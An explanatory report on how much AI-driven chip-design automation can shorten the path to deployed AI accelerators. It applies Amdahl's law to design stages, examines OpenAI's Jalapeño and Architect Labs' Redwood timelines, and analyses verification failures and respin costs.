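# What limits how much AI chip-design automation speeds up AI hardware

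## The path from chip design to data center, and the arithmetic of speeding up one stage

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly to train or run AI models, such as a data-center GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU. Engineers design these chips with electronic design automation (EDA), software that turns a description of what a chip should do into a layout that a factory can print. AI systems now do a growing part of the work that engineers used to do with this software, which makes design faster and cheaper.

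The industry badly wants this. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that chip complexity grows roughly 50% a year and design productivity about 20%. At those rates, the work of designing a leading chip grows by a quarter every year. Meanwhile, experienced engineers are retiring faster than graduates replace them.

After a chip is designed, other people still have to manufacture it, package it, test it for faults, build it into machines and write software for it. How much sooner AI hardware arrives when design gets faster depends on how much of the total time design takes, and on whether the other stages get faster or slower.

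### From architecture to tapeout

Architects start from targets for performance, power and cost. They decide which blocks the chip will contain, how much area each may take and how data will move between them, then hand over block diagrams and a rough floor plan. This stage takes mostly labor and judgment, but also computing time, because architects simulate many alternatives before choosing one. Wong and colleagues report that AI increasingly speeds up this search, since a simulator can score each candidate automatically.

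Logic designers then write the RTL (register-transfer level), the code that describes what the chip's logic does in each clock cycle. Labor limits this stage too, but only about 20–30% of the RTL is custom logic in most modern systems-on-chip, which combine processors, memory and interfaces on one piece of silicon. The rest of the RTL consists of blocks that the company licenses or reuses.

Verification means checking before manufacture that a design meets its specification. Verification engineers, usually the largest group in a chip design company, simulate the RTL on millions of randomly generated inputs. For some critical blocks, they also prove mathematically that no input can break a given rule. They record which behaviors the tests exercised, and the company freezes the RTL when that record is complete enough and no serious bug remains open. Labor and computing time both limit verification.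 One full round of tests on a complex chip can use thousands of processor core-hours, and engineers still have to think of unusual cases that the random inputs missed.

Physical design turns the frozen RTL code into a chip layout. Specialist engineers run tools that translate the RTL into a network of logic gates, place the gates on the die (the individual piece of silicon) and route the wires between them. They then check that every signal arrives on time and that the layout obeys the manufacturer's rules. These rules can fill more than 1,000 pages for a recent process node (a generation of manufacturing technology, such as N3 or N2 from the Taiwanese company TSMC). Tool run time and the labor of repairing violations both add to how long this takes. *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, 2023) models how long chips take to reach the market. It estimates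 the physical design effort by multiplying the number of transistors that engineers have not already laid out and verified, counting repeated blocks such as processor cores only once, by an effort per transistor that rises exponentially with newer nodes.

Tapeout is the date when the chip's designers hand the finished layout to the foundry, a company such as TSMC that manufactures other firms' designs. Ning and colleagues observe that architects have little control over the process after tapeout.

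### From masks to the data center

The foundry first makes a mask set, the patterned plates (one or more per chip layer) through which lithography prints the design on wafers. Computers correct the patterns for optical distortion, and then machines make the plates. Wafer fabrication follows, with thousands of processing steps spread over months. Physical processes and queues determine the fab cycle time, which is the calendar time from a wafer's first step to its last. A customer can pay for priority, but more engineering labor at the design company can't speed up physical steps such as metal deposition.

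Packaging and test, another stage dominated by physical processes, turns finished wafers into usable chips. The foundry or a specialist assembly firm cuts each wafer into dies, tests them and mounts the good ones. Most AI accelerators use advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, which joins the compute dies and their memory on one base layer. The memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of DRAM that sit beside the compute dies.

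The first working samples to come back from the foundry are called first silicon. In bring-up, engineers power on these samples, find their faults and qualify the chip for volume production. Much of this is skilled labor, so AI may help, but part of it is waiting. A typical stress test runs chips at high temperature for 72 to 168 hours. Engineers can use firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip, to work around some faults, but others require a respin, which is another tapeout with some or all of the masks remade.

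In system integration, engineers at the chip company and its manufacturing partners put working chips onto boards and into racks, with power, cooling and networking. Both their labor and the physical building and testing take time. Customers now buy larger systems, which depend on more kinds of chips. In January 2026, NVIDIA described its new Rubin generation as six new chips designed together as one platform, so a late network chip can delay the system even when the GPU is finished.

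Meanwhile, software engineers write drivers, which let an operating system use the chip; compilers, which translate AI models into its instructions; and kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying matrices. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), which describes the company's own accelerators, also lists a communication library, a runtime, and tools for monitoring and debugging chips in production. Labor limits how fast this software gets written, and Meta has already built AI agents that write kernels.

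Deployment is the stage in which operators and builders install finished systems in a data center. How quickly they can do this depends on buildings, cooling and electric power. NVIDIA expects factory-assembled modules to cut construction from about six months to as little as 14 days if the site is ready, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026).

Labor and computing time mostly limit the stages before tapeout, and physical processes mostly limit the stages after it. Bring-up and software are exceptions because they need a great deal of skilled labor, and an AI system that is good at chip design may well be good at them too. An estimate of how much design automation speeds up AI hardware should therefore state which stages it includes.

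### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when some proposed building faster machines by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, replied that about 40% of the instructions in real programs were for data-management housekeeping, which appeared inherently sequential. Even if this overhead were cut substantially, it alone would limit a machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. The paper contains no equations, and the formula now known as Amdahl's law came later.

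Call the original total time 1. A stage takes a share p of it, and that stage becomes k times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the faster stage now takes p/k, so

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

The speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large k becomes. For example, if half of a program has to run sequentially, the maximum speedup is two, no matter how many processors work on the other half (HPCwire, *Compilers and More*, 2015).

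Here is the same case for a chip, with invented round numbers. Suppose a project takes 36 months from start to deployment, and design, including verification and physical design, takes 18 of them. Then p is one half.

| Design becomes | Design time (months) | Total time (months) | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| no faster | 18 | 36 | 1.00 |
| 2 times faster | 9 | 27 | 1.33 |
| 4 times faster | 4.5 | 22.5 | 1.60 |
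| 10 times faster | 1.8 | 19.8 | 1.82 |
| free and instant | 0 | 18 | 2.00 |

Halving an 18-month design stage saves nine months, and halving it again saves four and a half. Once design is ten times faster, it takes 1.8 months, so even a perfect design tool could save only that much more. Cutting the time spent on the other stages by a fifth would save twice as much, 3.6 months.

The answer is also sensitive to p, which is easy to overstate. Suppose AI doubles the speed of everything in design except verification, and verification takes half of the 18 months. Now p is a quarter, the total falls only to 31.5 months, and the speedup is 1.14. Wong and colleagues say that verification consumes up to 70% of project effort, which makes this more than a quibble. (Effort is not calendar time, though. Seventy percent of the engineer-hours can fit into a much smaller share of the months if enough people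 work side by side.)

### Where the formula misleads

Chip companies work to overlap the stages, whereas Amdahl's law adds them up as if each began when the last one ended. Software teams, for example, start before the chip is made by running the RTL on emulators, which are large arrays of reprogrammable chips that imitate the design. Emulators run at around 50 MHz, which is slow for a chip but about a thousand times faster than simulation on an ordinary processor. When stages overlap, the finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before.

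Suppose the software for the 36-month project takes 22 months and can start at month 12, when the RTL is stable enough to emulate. The software is then ready at month 34, two months before the hardware, so hiring more programmers would not shorten the project. If design time is halved, the RTL is stable at month 6, the hardware is ready at month 27 and the software at month 28, which makes software the bottleneck. If design took no time at all, the hardware would take 18 months but the software would still take 22, so the maximum speedup drops from 2 to about 1.6. Packaging likewise cannot begin until every type of die in the package has arrived, so Ning and colleagues count only the slowest die's fabrication time rather than adding the times together.

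Work also returns to earlier stages. Designers revise the RTL when verification finds a bug, physical designers revise the layout when a signal arrives late, and a fault in first silicon can mean making new masks and fabricating the chip again. Wong and colleagues write that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and that each new mask set adds months.

So the time after tapeout depends partly on the design work. If a hurried design process lets one more serious bug through and the respin takes six months, the 27 months in the example become 33, and two-thirds of the saving is lost. But if the original 36 months already included a six-month respin that better verification would have prevented, then halving design time and avoiding the respin gives 21 months. Instant, flawless design would give 12 months, a threefold speedup, which is above the formula's maximum of two. The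 formula leaves out the quality of AI's design work, which may matter as much as its speed.

Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out, in a note printed with a 2007 reissue of Amdahl's paper, that Amdahl's argument assumes a problem of fixed size, and that the sequential share of the work shrinks toward zero on larger problems. Chip designers can also choose a larger problem. A company whose engineers become twice as productive could finish the same chip sooner, or it could spend the same 18 months on a more ambitious one. Growing complexity will absorb some of the gain either way. If the work per chip grows by a quarter each year, about three years of growth cancel out a doubling of productivity.

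### Time to deployment, cadence and volume

"Faster" can mean at least three things. Time to first deployment is the time from the start of a design to the day the first systems do useful work. Cadence is the interval between successive chip generations. Volume is the number of chips delivered in a given period. Amdahl's law, as applied above, covers only time to first deployment.

The time between chip releases can be shorter than the time it takes to develop a chip because companies work on several generations at once. In *NVIDIA's 'Revolutionary' Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*, Zuhair reported in January 2026 that Rubin had been in development for three years and that its production ran alongside that of its predecessor, Blackwell. NVIDIA describes its cadence as annual, which is consistent with a three-year development time if about three generations are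 under way at any time.

Meta (2026) puts the usual interval between new AI chips at one to two years, and its own at six months or less. Any one chip takes much longer to develop, and Meta says hardware often reaches production two years after its designers guessed what workloads it would run. Meta keeps the interval between chips short largely through reuse. It builds its accelerators from chiplets, small dies that it can upgrade separately, and three successive generations fit the same chassis, rack and network.

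In the 36-month example, a company with a single design team that moves straight from one chip to the next would start a new generation every 18 months. Halving design time would cut that interval to nine months, provided the later stages could handle a new chip that often. The company would produce new generations twice as often, but each chip would still take 27 months to reach deployment, only 1.33 times faster than before. If AI labor were cheap but no faster than human labor, the company could instead run two design teams in parallel. It would also release a chip every nine months, but each chip would still take 36 months. A new feature, such as support for a number format that AI researchers had just invented, would take as long as before to arrive unless it could be added to a design already under way.

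Volume also depends on other factors. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that Rubin was in full production. In its November 17 results, it listed the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs, as shipped. In early December, 박 reported shipments of more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs. A forecast that "Rubin arrives in 2026" could mean any of these three milestones.

Ning and colleagues separate the effects of cycle time and production rate in their model of fabrication. Leaving aside any queue before production starts, the time to make an order is the fab cycle time plus the number of wafers in the order divided by the number the foundry produces per month. With an illustrative cycle time of four months and an allotment of 10,000 wafers a month, a batch of 100 sample wafers takes barely more than four months. An order of 120,000 wafers takes 16 months, 12 of which come from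 the production rate. Finishing the design nine months sooner brings both orders forward by nine months if the foundry has room, but the allotment is still 10,000 wafers a month. If an older chip was already using those wafers, the new one displaces it, and the gain is more computing per wafer, not more wafers.

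## How much time AI has saved in chip design so far

The 18 months of design in the example above is at the short end of what people in the industry consider normal. Schwiger (2026) writes in *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* that an advanced chip takes 18 to 24 months to develop, and often longer. An ASIC (a chip designed for one application or customer) typically takes 18 to 24 months to design from scratch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (2026). The analyst Brendan Burke writes in Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* that 18 to 24 months from concept to tapeout is "considered fast" for a leading AI accelerator. None of the three sources cites data, so these figures are rules of thumb.

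Good figures for how that time divides are hard to find. Burke writes that architecture, RTL, verification, timing closure (getting every signal to arrive on time), physical design and packaging qualification each take quarters. If each took two quarters and they ran one after another, they would take three years, so companies must already overlap them a good deal.

Engineers' work and tool run time are also hard to separate, because they alternate. An engineer starts a run, waits for hours, reads the logs, changes something and starts again. Futurum reports that Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, told an industry forum that the team has hundreds of AI agents do this overnight for verification, timing closure and area reduction. If a run takes six hours and an engineer checks the results once a day, an agent that reads the logs as soon as each run ends could fit in nearly four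 runs a day, even though the tool is no faster. After that, only faster tools or fewer runs would save more time.

### When Jalapeño's nine months began

The best-known evidence that AI shortens chip design comes from Jalapeño, OpenAI's first accelerator, which is designed for inference (running trained models). On June 24, 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Broadcom, which helps other companies develop custom accelerators, announced that they had taken Jalapeño from initial design to tapeout in nine months with help from OpenAI's models. They believe this is the fastest development cycle ever for an advanced, high-performance ASIC.

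"Initial design" could mean several things. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers the August presentation by OpenAI's engineers, describes the nine months as running from initial RTL to tapeout. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, date the tapeout to November 2025, so the first RTL dates from about February 2025. They also give a longer count of about 16 months, starting when OpenAI began hiring the team in mid-2024.

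Some of the work began earlier. By October 2024, OpenAI had been planning a chip for around a year and had a team of about 20, led by engineers who had built TPUs at Google, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an October 2025 podcast from OpenAI that the company had been designing a chip with Broadcom for about 18 months, or since roughly April 2024.

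In February 2025, just as the nine-month period was starting, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a team of 40 people and would finalize its design "in the next few months" (*OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, carried in The Edge Malaysia). Reuters's sources described a chip that could also train models, which Jalapeño isn't designed to do, so OpenAI may have changed its plans and redone part of the design. Either way, the engineers had already done months of architectural work when they wrote the first RTL.

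| Date | Event | Months from tapeout |
|---|---|---|
| About October 2023 | OpenAI starts planning a chip | −25 |
| About April 2024 | Work with Broadcom begins | −19 |
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the design team | −16 |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept | about −12 |
| About February 2025 | Initial RTL | −9 |
| November 2025 | Tapeout | 0 |
| About May 2026 | First silicon | +6 |
| June 24, 2026 | OpenAI announces that samples are running in its lab | +7 |
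| Late August 2026 | A revised version is in the fab; qualification continues | +9 |
| End of 2026 | Planned first deployment | +13 |
| 2027 | Planned production ramp, with most output late in the year | +14 to +25 |
| First half of 2028 | Planned full production | +26 to +31 |

The usual 18 to 24 months is counted from the concept, so Jalapeño's development time should be too. OpenAI's timeline, as ServeTheHome describes it, puts the architecture concept in late 2024, about 12 months before tapeout, so Jalapeño took 6 to 12 months less than usual. Comparing the nine months directly with the usual figure would overstate the saving as 9 to 15 months. Counting from the first hiring would reduce it to 2 to 8 months, but that's slightly unfair because an established chip company would already have a team.

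### What Broadcom supplied and what AI did

Even the 6 to 12 months can't all be due to AI. OpenAI credits the speed to its own models, Broadcom's expertise in silicon implementation, and designing hardware and software together. According to *Meet Jalapeño* (Hertz, 2026), OpenAI led the architecture and Broadcom turned it into silicon. Broadcom also supplied its Tomahawk networking chips, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica contributed to the boards and racks.

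Broadcom contributed a lot of existing technology and experience. It reuses much of its logic from one custom design to the next, which Tom's Hardware gives as another way to shorten the schedule. Burke points to Broadcom's decade of work on advanced packaging, much of it for Google's TPUs, and expects that without such a partner the timeline would lengthen toward the industry norm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the OpenAI podcast that the company could not have built its own chip "from a total standstill" without Broadcom.

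Schwiger noted in June that the companies had not said which engineering tasks AI helped with. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that AI had explored possible implementations, shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, and optimized the chip's arithmetic circuits.

Brockman had given a more revealing account on the podcast about a month before tapeout. He said the models found large area savings in components that people had already optimized, though he didn't think any of these optimizations was beyond human designers. An expert would typically recognize the optimization as something about 20 items down their own list, which the team would have needed another month to reach. With a deadline approaching, the engineers let the models keep optimizing and put off looking at the changes.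 According to OpenAI figures reported by Shan and colleagues, AI assistance reduced the area of the vector units by 8% and the area of the matrix engine by 10%.

In that episode, the deadline didn't change, and AI was used to improve the chip. Brockman also said that AI had helped with the schedule, but none of these accounts includes an estimate of how long the design would have taken without it. An experienced team and Broadcom's ready-made parts also contributed, so 6 to 12 months is closer to an upper limit on AI's share than to an estimate of it.

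### Thirteen months from tapeout to first deployment

Reuters' sources expected a finished chip roughly six months after tapeout, unless OpenAI paid substantially more for faster manufacturing, and that seems to be about how long it took. Shan and colleagues wrote in late August 2026 that OpenAI had had only three months of bring-up on actual silicon, so the first samples arrived around May. That date is hard to reconcile with the Hot Chips timeline, which shows Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running in early 2026. Perhaps OpenAI was referring to an emulator, or had a few samples sooner. By the June announcement, samples were running AI models in the lab at the clock speed and power planned for production.

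Two months later OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and developing its software. A revised version, B0, was already in the fab, and Shan and colleagues estimated that its performance per watt was about 25% higher than the first silicon's. They expected OpenAI to gather reliability data with its data-center partners through January.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a collaboration with Broadcom, which planned to start deploying racks in the second half of 2026. In June 2026, Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reported that Broadcom expected commercial use at Microsoft and other partners by the end of the year. By August, "a limited number" of systems were expected in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Hertz reports that Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, described the late-2026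 phase as "small prototype development", with a ramp-up in 2027 and "full tilt" output in the first half of 2028.

As of December 5, 2026, there was no public report of a first deployment. The latest news was that OpenAI was in talks to put about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips in a data center it would lease (The Information, *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*). That is about 3% of the 10 gigawatts OpenAI and Broadcom plan to deploy by the end of 2029.

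If OpenAI puts its first systems to work at the end of December, 13 months after tapeout, the stages after tapeout will have taken longer than the nine months from initial RTL to tapeout, and about as long as the whole design from concept onward. If those later stages would have taken 13 months anyway, the project would have needed 31 to 37 months from concept to first deployment with a conventional design process, compared with 25 for Jalapeño. Design went 1.5 to 2 times faster than usual, but the whole project would be only about 1.2 to 1.5 times faster. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027, about 25 months after tapeout. Measured from concept to that point, the project would be only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster.

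Shan and colleagues date the tapeout of NVIDIA's Rubin to October 2025, only a month before Jalapeño's. Rubin had been in development for about three years by January 2026, so NVIDIA took far longer than OpenAI to reach tapeout. Yet by early December 2026 NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, while OpenAI was still looking for places to put its first large batch. That put NVIDIA roughly a year ahead in volume. NVIDIA has taken many data-center GPUs through the stages after tapeout, while Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip.

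### Redwood and other claims

A much larger saving comes from Redwood, an accelerator that Architect Labs announced on August 27, 2026 for robots, drones and other devices that must run AI models on little power. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company's AI system then generated all the RTL, test environments, formal proofs, firmware and drivers in under two weeks. The tests exercised more than 95% of the code and of the listed behaviors in every block, and the engineers found no bugs when they first moved the design from simulation to hardware.

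That hardware is an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A small version of Redwood runs on one at 250 MHz and executes open-weight language models in real time. This is good evidence that the logic works, but the announcement describes no physical design for manufacturing, tapeout, mask set, wafers, packaging or bring-up. An FPGA also comes with clock circuits and memory interfaces that a chip's designers would otherwise have to provide. Architect Labs reports 3.4 times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for such devices, but it projected Redwood's figure for Samsung's 8 nm process from FPGA measurements.

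Redwood's two weeks should therefore be compared with the RTL and verification portion of Jalapeño's nine months, not with the usual 18 to 24 months, which include physical design. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Redwood is a chip for small devices. Still, if the same method worked on a data-center accelerator, it would remove most of the labor from what is usually the most labor-intensive part of the project.

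Architect Labs says that when the architects change the specification, the system can regenerate, verify and redeploy the hardware in under 48 hours, except in full-chip runs, where the run time of the EDA tools limits the speed. Ho's overnight agents would face the same limit.

Meta's claim, also from 2026, of six months or less between chips isn't comparable with these figures because it measures how often new chips come out, not how long one takes to design.

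### How to judge a design-time claim

| | Jalapeño | Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Reported time | 9 months | Under 2 weeks |
| Clock starts | Initial RTL | Written specification |
| Clock stops | Tapeout | Verified design running on an FPGA |
| Size and node | Compute die of about 840 mm², TSMC N3P | No die; projections for Samsung 8 nm |
| Ready-made parts | Broadcom's logic, packaging and networking | The FPGA and its interfaces |
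| Silicon | Samples since about May 2026 | None announced |

The start and end points need the most scrutiny, because a company can change the headline figure by many months by choosing different ones, without saying anything false about the engineering. OpenAI's announcement describes its nine months in two ways. The main text has "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out", but a summary line at the top has "from design to production", and production won't ramp up until 2027. A reader who took the summary line literally would conclude that AI had also shortened manufacturing.

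Die size and process node indicate how hard a chip was to design. Tom's Hardware estimated from photographs that Jalapeño's compute die covers about 840 mm², just under the 858 mm² that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño uses the N3P node and that Rubin's compute die is similar in size and on the same node, so Jalapeño is a full-scale accelerator. But die area can overstate the design work, because engineers design a repeated block only once and the photographs show a highly repetitive floor plan. The number of unique transistors would be a better measure, but companies rarely publish it.

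Reuse is a legitimate way to save time, and most chip projects rely on it, but a forecast depends on whether the saving will grow as AI improves. Broadcom's existing logic and packaging would have saved human engineers the same months, and a company without such a partner will not get that saving by buying more AI labor. A claim that AI saved time is stronger when the developer lists what it licensed or inherited, and stronger still when the developer can also compare the project with an earlier one by the same team.

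Working silicon matters because the first tapeout may not work, and a second one can use up the time saved in design. Lab samples show that the foundry could build the chip and that it runs, but qualification must still test whether it will keep running in thousands of machines.

Burke suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip ships faster than its first. OpenAI said in August that the second chip was deep in development, and Sweezy's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* reports that it is due in 2028, with yearly updates after that. A long delay would be evidence against a lasting change in design speed, but a quick arrival would prove less than Burke implies, because the second chip can reuse the first one's architecture, software and racks. That reuse could make follow-on chips arrive faster even if AI got no better at designing them.

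## Verification failures and the cost of a second tapeout

OpenAI's decision to revise Jalapeño after first silicon was normal. Most chips need at least one respin before production because verification can't cover everything a chip might do. A respin takes months, no matter how quickly engineers finished the design.

### Why faults escape verification

A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. An adder has no memory, but most of a chip does, and the chip's next step depends on what that memory holds. Each extra bit of storage doubles the number of possible states. A block with 300 bits of storage has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and an accelerator holds billions of bits.

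Formal verification tools use mathematical proofs to check a design without trying every input. They work well on arithmetic and small control circuits, but they run out of time or memory on large designs, and a proof covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. Random simulation can exercise a whole chip, but it reaches a tiny fraction of the states. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification*, verification complexity is roughly the square of design complexity, so doubling a chip's complexity makes it about four times as hard to verify.

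Verification also misses faults because emulators and simulators are too slow to run much software. One second of work on an accelerator with a 2 GHz clock takes 40 seconds on a 50 MHz emulator and 11 hours on a simulator a thousand times slower. One day of training would take the emulator 40 days. In *Verification Fails To Keep Up*, a Semiconductor Engineering panel discussion, Dinesha Rao of the EDA company Cadence said that designers have no way to run system-level tests before tapeout, and that the fastest way to run them is on silicon. That's a little too strong, since teams do start operating systems and run short pieces of AI models on emulators. But a fault that appears only after hours of heavy use, when several parts of the chip compete for the same memory, will probably first appear in the lab. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* makes the same point,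 that a finished product can still fail even if every block is correct, every proof passes and the software boots in emulation.

Electrical behavior is harder still to check. RTL simulation treats each signal as a 0 or a 1, but real wires carry voltages. The circuits that generate clocks and drive fast links between chips are analog, so they are sensitive to noise, temperature and small variations in manufacturing. In digital circuits, the supply voltage dips when thousands of multipliers start at once. This slows the gates, so a signal that was on time in the model arrives late in the chip. Engineers simulate these effects with separate tools, but only for a limited set of conditions.

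Logic errors are still the most common reason for a respin. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* ranks the leading causes in a 2022 industry survey as logic or functional flaws, analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of manufactured dies that work). It also reports that logic or functional flaws accounted for about half of the failures. Analog faults probably matter less for accelerators than their rank suggests. Siemens' *Part 12*, a blog post on the same survey, reports that analog problems caused respins in nearly half of the designs with under a million gates, and many of those designs are small sensor chips.

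Some logic errors begin in the specification, before anyone writes RTL. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the EDA company Synopsys attributes 70% of respins to design errors that follow from changes in the specification. If the designer and the verification engineer both work from an outdated or ambiguous specification, the chip can pass every test and still behave incorrectly.

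### Metal-only and all-layer respins

Foundries form a chip's transistors in the base layers, then connect them with metal layers above, about 18 at a leading node. If engineers can fix a fault by rewiring existing transistors, they need new masks only for the metal layers that change.

Designers prepare for bugs found after tapeout by scattering unconnected spare gates across the die. To add a missing condition to a control circuit, for example, they wire in a few nearby spare gates, ideally by changing only the lowest two or three metal layers. Companies also ask the foundry to set aside some wafers once the base layers are finished. The corrected version can start from those wafers, which saves about a month.

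Other fixes need a larger memory, a different analog circuit or more gates than the spares can supply. The company then has to change the base layers and start again with blank wafers.

| | Metal-only respin | All-layer respin |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Wiring | Transistors and wiring |
| Mask cost at 3 nm | Up to about $20 million, less if only a few layers change | About $30–40 million |
| Time in the fab | About 3 months | About 4 months |
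| Total delay assumed below | 4 months | 6 months |

The last row is an assumption. It adds one month to the fab time for a metal-only respin and two months for an all-layer respin, to cover finding the fault, correcting the layout, making the masks, and packaging and testing the new chips.

Mask costs have risen steeply. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) puts a mask set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for nodes from 90 to 45 nm, more than $10 million at 7 nm and approaching $40 million at 3 nm. According to an engineer who commented on the article, even a partial respin that changes the base layers costs nearly as much as a full set, because it usually also changes most of the lower metal layers, which need the finest printing.

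For a large AI chip company, the lost time costs far more than the masks. Wong and colleagues write that even a three-month delay costs billions of dollars. The mask bill may be a bigger burden for a startup. SemiAnalysis worked with startups that spent $50–75 million in total on a 7 nm chip, including software. A second mask set at 3 nm could cost about half that.

Intel's server processors show how the time spent on respins adds up. According to SemiAnalysis, Ice Lake first powered on in December 2018, went through six revisions and launched 28 months later, in April 2021, an average of nearly five months per revision. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, went through 12 versions in about two years. By a common naming convention, a new letter (A0 to B0) marks a change to the base layers and a new number (A0 to A1) a change to metal only. On that reading, four of the 11 changes to Sapphire Rapids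 involved the base layers and seven were metal only. A new version appeared about every two months, which is less time than a full trip through the fab takes, so Intel must have overlapped the revisions or started many of them from part-finished wafers. If OpenAI uses the same convention, Jalapeño's B0 was an all-layer respin.

### How often the first tapeout succeeds

The main source of figures on respins is a survey by Siemens, whose EDA division sells verification tools, and the Wilson Research Group. It measures first-silicon success, the share of projects that go into production without a respin.

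| Edition | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Typical before 2022 | About 30% | About two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | "Most" |

Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 604 people, 320 working on ASICs and other integrated circuits and 284 on FPGAs. The 5% is a share of the first group only, or about 16 people. For a random sample of 320, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, far too small to explain the fall from 14.4%.

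For the other 95%, Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, a blog post by its chief verification scientist, Harry Foster, gives no numerical breakdown and reports only that the "overwhelming majority" of respondents needed multiple spins (more than one tapeout). Foster lists logic errors as a major cause of respins, along with firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing, and warns that the data do not establish why first-silicon success has fallen.

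Participants also reported that verification takes 49% of project time on average, according to Siemens. This isn't directly comparable with the 60–70% that Foster considers appropriate in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025), because Foster's figure is a share of engineering effort rather than calendar time.

The trend may be overstated, because Siemens designed the questions and analyzed the answers, and it sells verification tools, so it benefits when customers worry about verification. As precautions for the 2024 edition, Siemens left out its own sales team's customer list and had Wilson Research Group carry out the survey, according to its *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*. Schirrmeister, whose company competes with Siemens, told the Semiconductor Engineering panel that Synopsys's own survey looked "not quite as bad", though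 the trend was in the same direction.

Recruitment is a bigger problem. Siemens's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that until 2022 participants came from industry lists, including the members of Siemens's own training site. From 2024 a sample provider found participants and screened them for relevant experience, which brought in more people responsible for whole systems. They may well count failures that a verification engineer would not. (The company's 2024 report instead describes that year's sample as a random draw from several acquired industry lists.) So part of the drop from 24% to 14% may come from asking different people. The drop from 14.4% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because both editions recruited the same way. But the survey counts participants rather than chips, and several of them could work on the same project.

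Many of the other 95% of first chips may still have been usable, even if the 5% is accurate. Schirrmeister said he had never seen a functionally correct chip, only chips that were correct apart from a list of known faults, called errata, which software has to avoid. He added that companies now also respin chips that work but miss their performance or power targets. Some respin to improve yield, as NVIDIA did when it changed a Blackwell mask in 2024.

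Some respins are also planned, and Schirrmeister says some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. If real workloads run properly only on silicon, and each month of delay costs hundreds of millions of dollars, it can make sense to tape out early, start writing software on imperfect chips and fix the faults in a second version. A company that does this lowers the survey's success rate even though it hasn't made a mistake.

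Foster argues in the 2025 article that the decline is especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including cloud providers, because they underestimate verification. AI developers that start designing chips are in much the same position, unless they hire experienced engineers or work with a partner, as OpenAI did.

### Expected delay from respins

Let t be the time that one respin adds. Let P1 be the share of projects that need at least one respin, P2 the share that need at least two, and so on. Then

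expected delay = t × (P1 + P2 + P3 + …)

The 2026 survey gives P1 = 0.95, but the later terms require an assumption. If half of the chips that come back from a respin need another one, P2 is 0.475, P3 is about 0.24, and all the terms add up to 1.9 respins per project.

| Scenario | Expected respins | Delay at 4 months each | Delay at 6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% succeed first time; nobody needs a second respin | 0.70 | 2.8 months | 4.2 months |
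| 5% succeed first time; nobody needs a second respin | 0.95 | 3.8 months | 5.7 months |
| 5% succeed first time; half of respins fail | 1.90 | 7.6 months | 11.4 months |
| Both failure rates halved | 0.63 | 2.5 months | 3.8 months |

If every respin works, the fall in first-silicon success from 30% to 5% adds an average of only a quarter of a respin per project, or 1 to 1.5 months. The failure rate of respins matters more, because the delay doubles if half of them fail.

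These delays are measured against a perfect first chip, so a company that has scheduled two respins will not be late if it needs them. They are also somewhat too high for companies that overlap revisions, as Intel seems to have done, or that use the time to write software they needed anyway.

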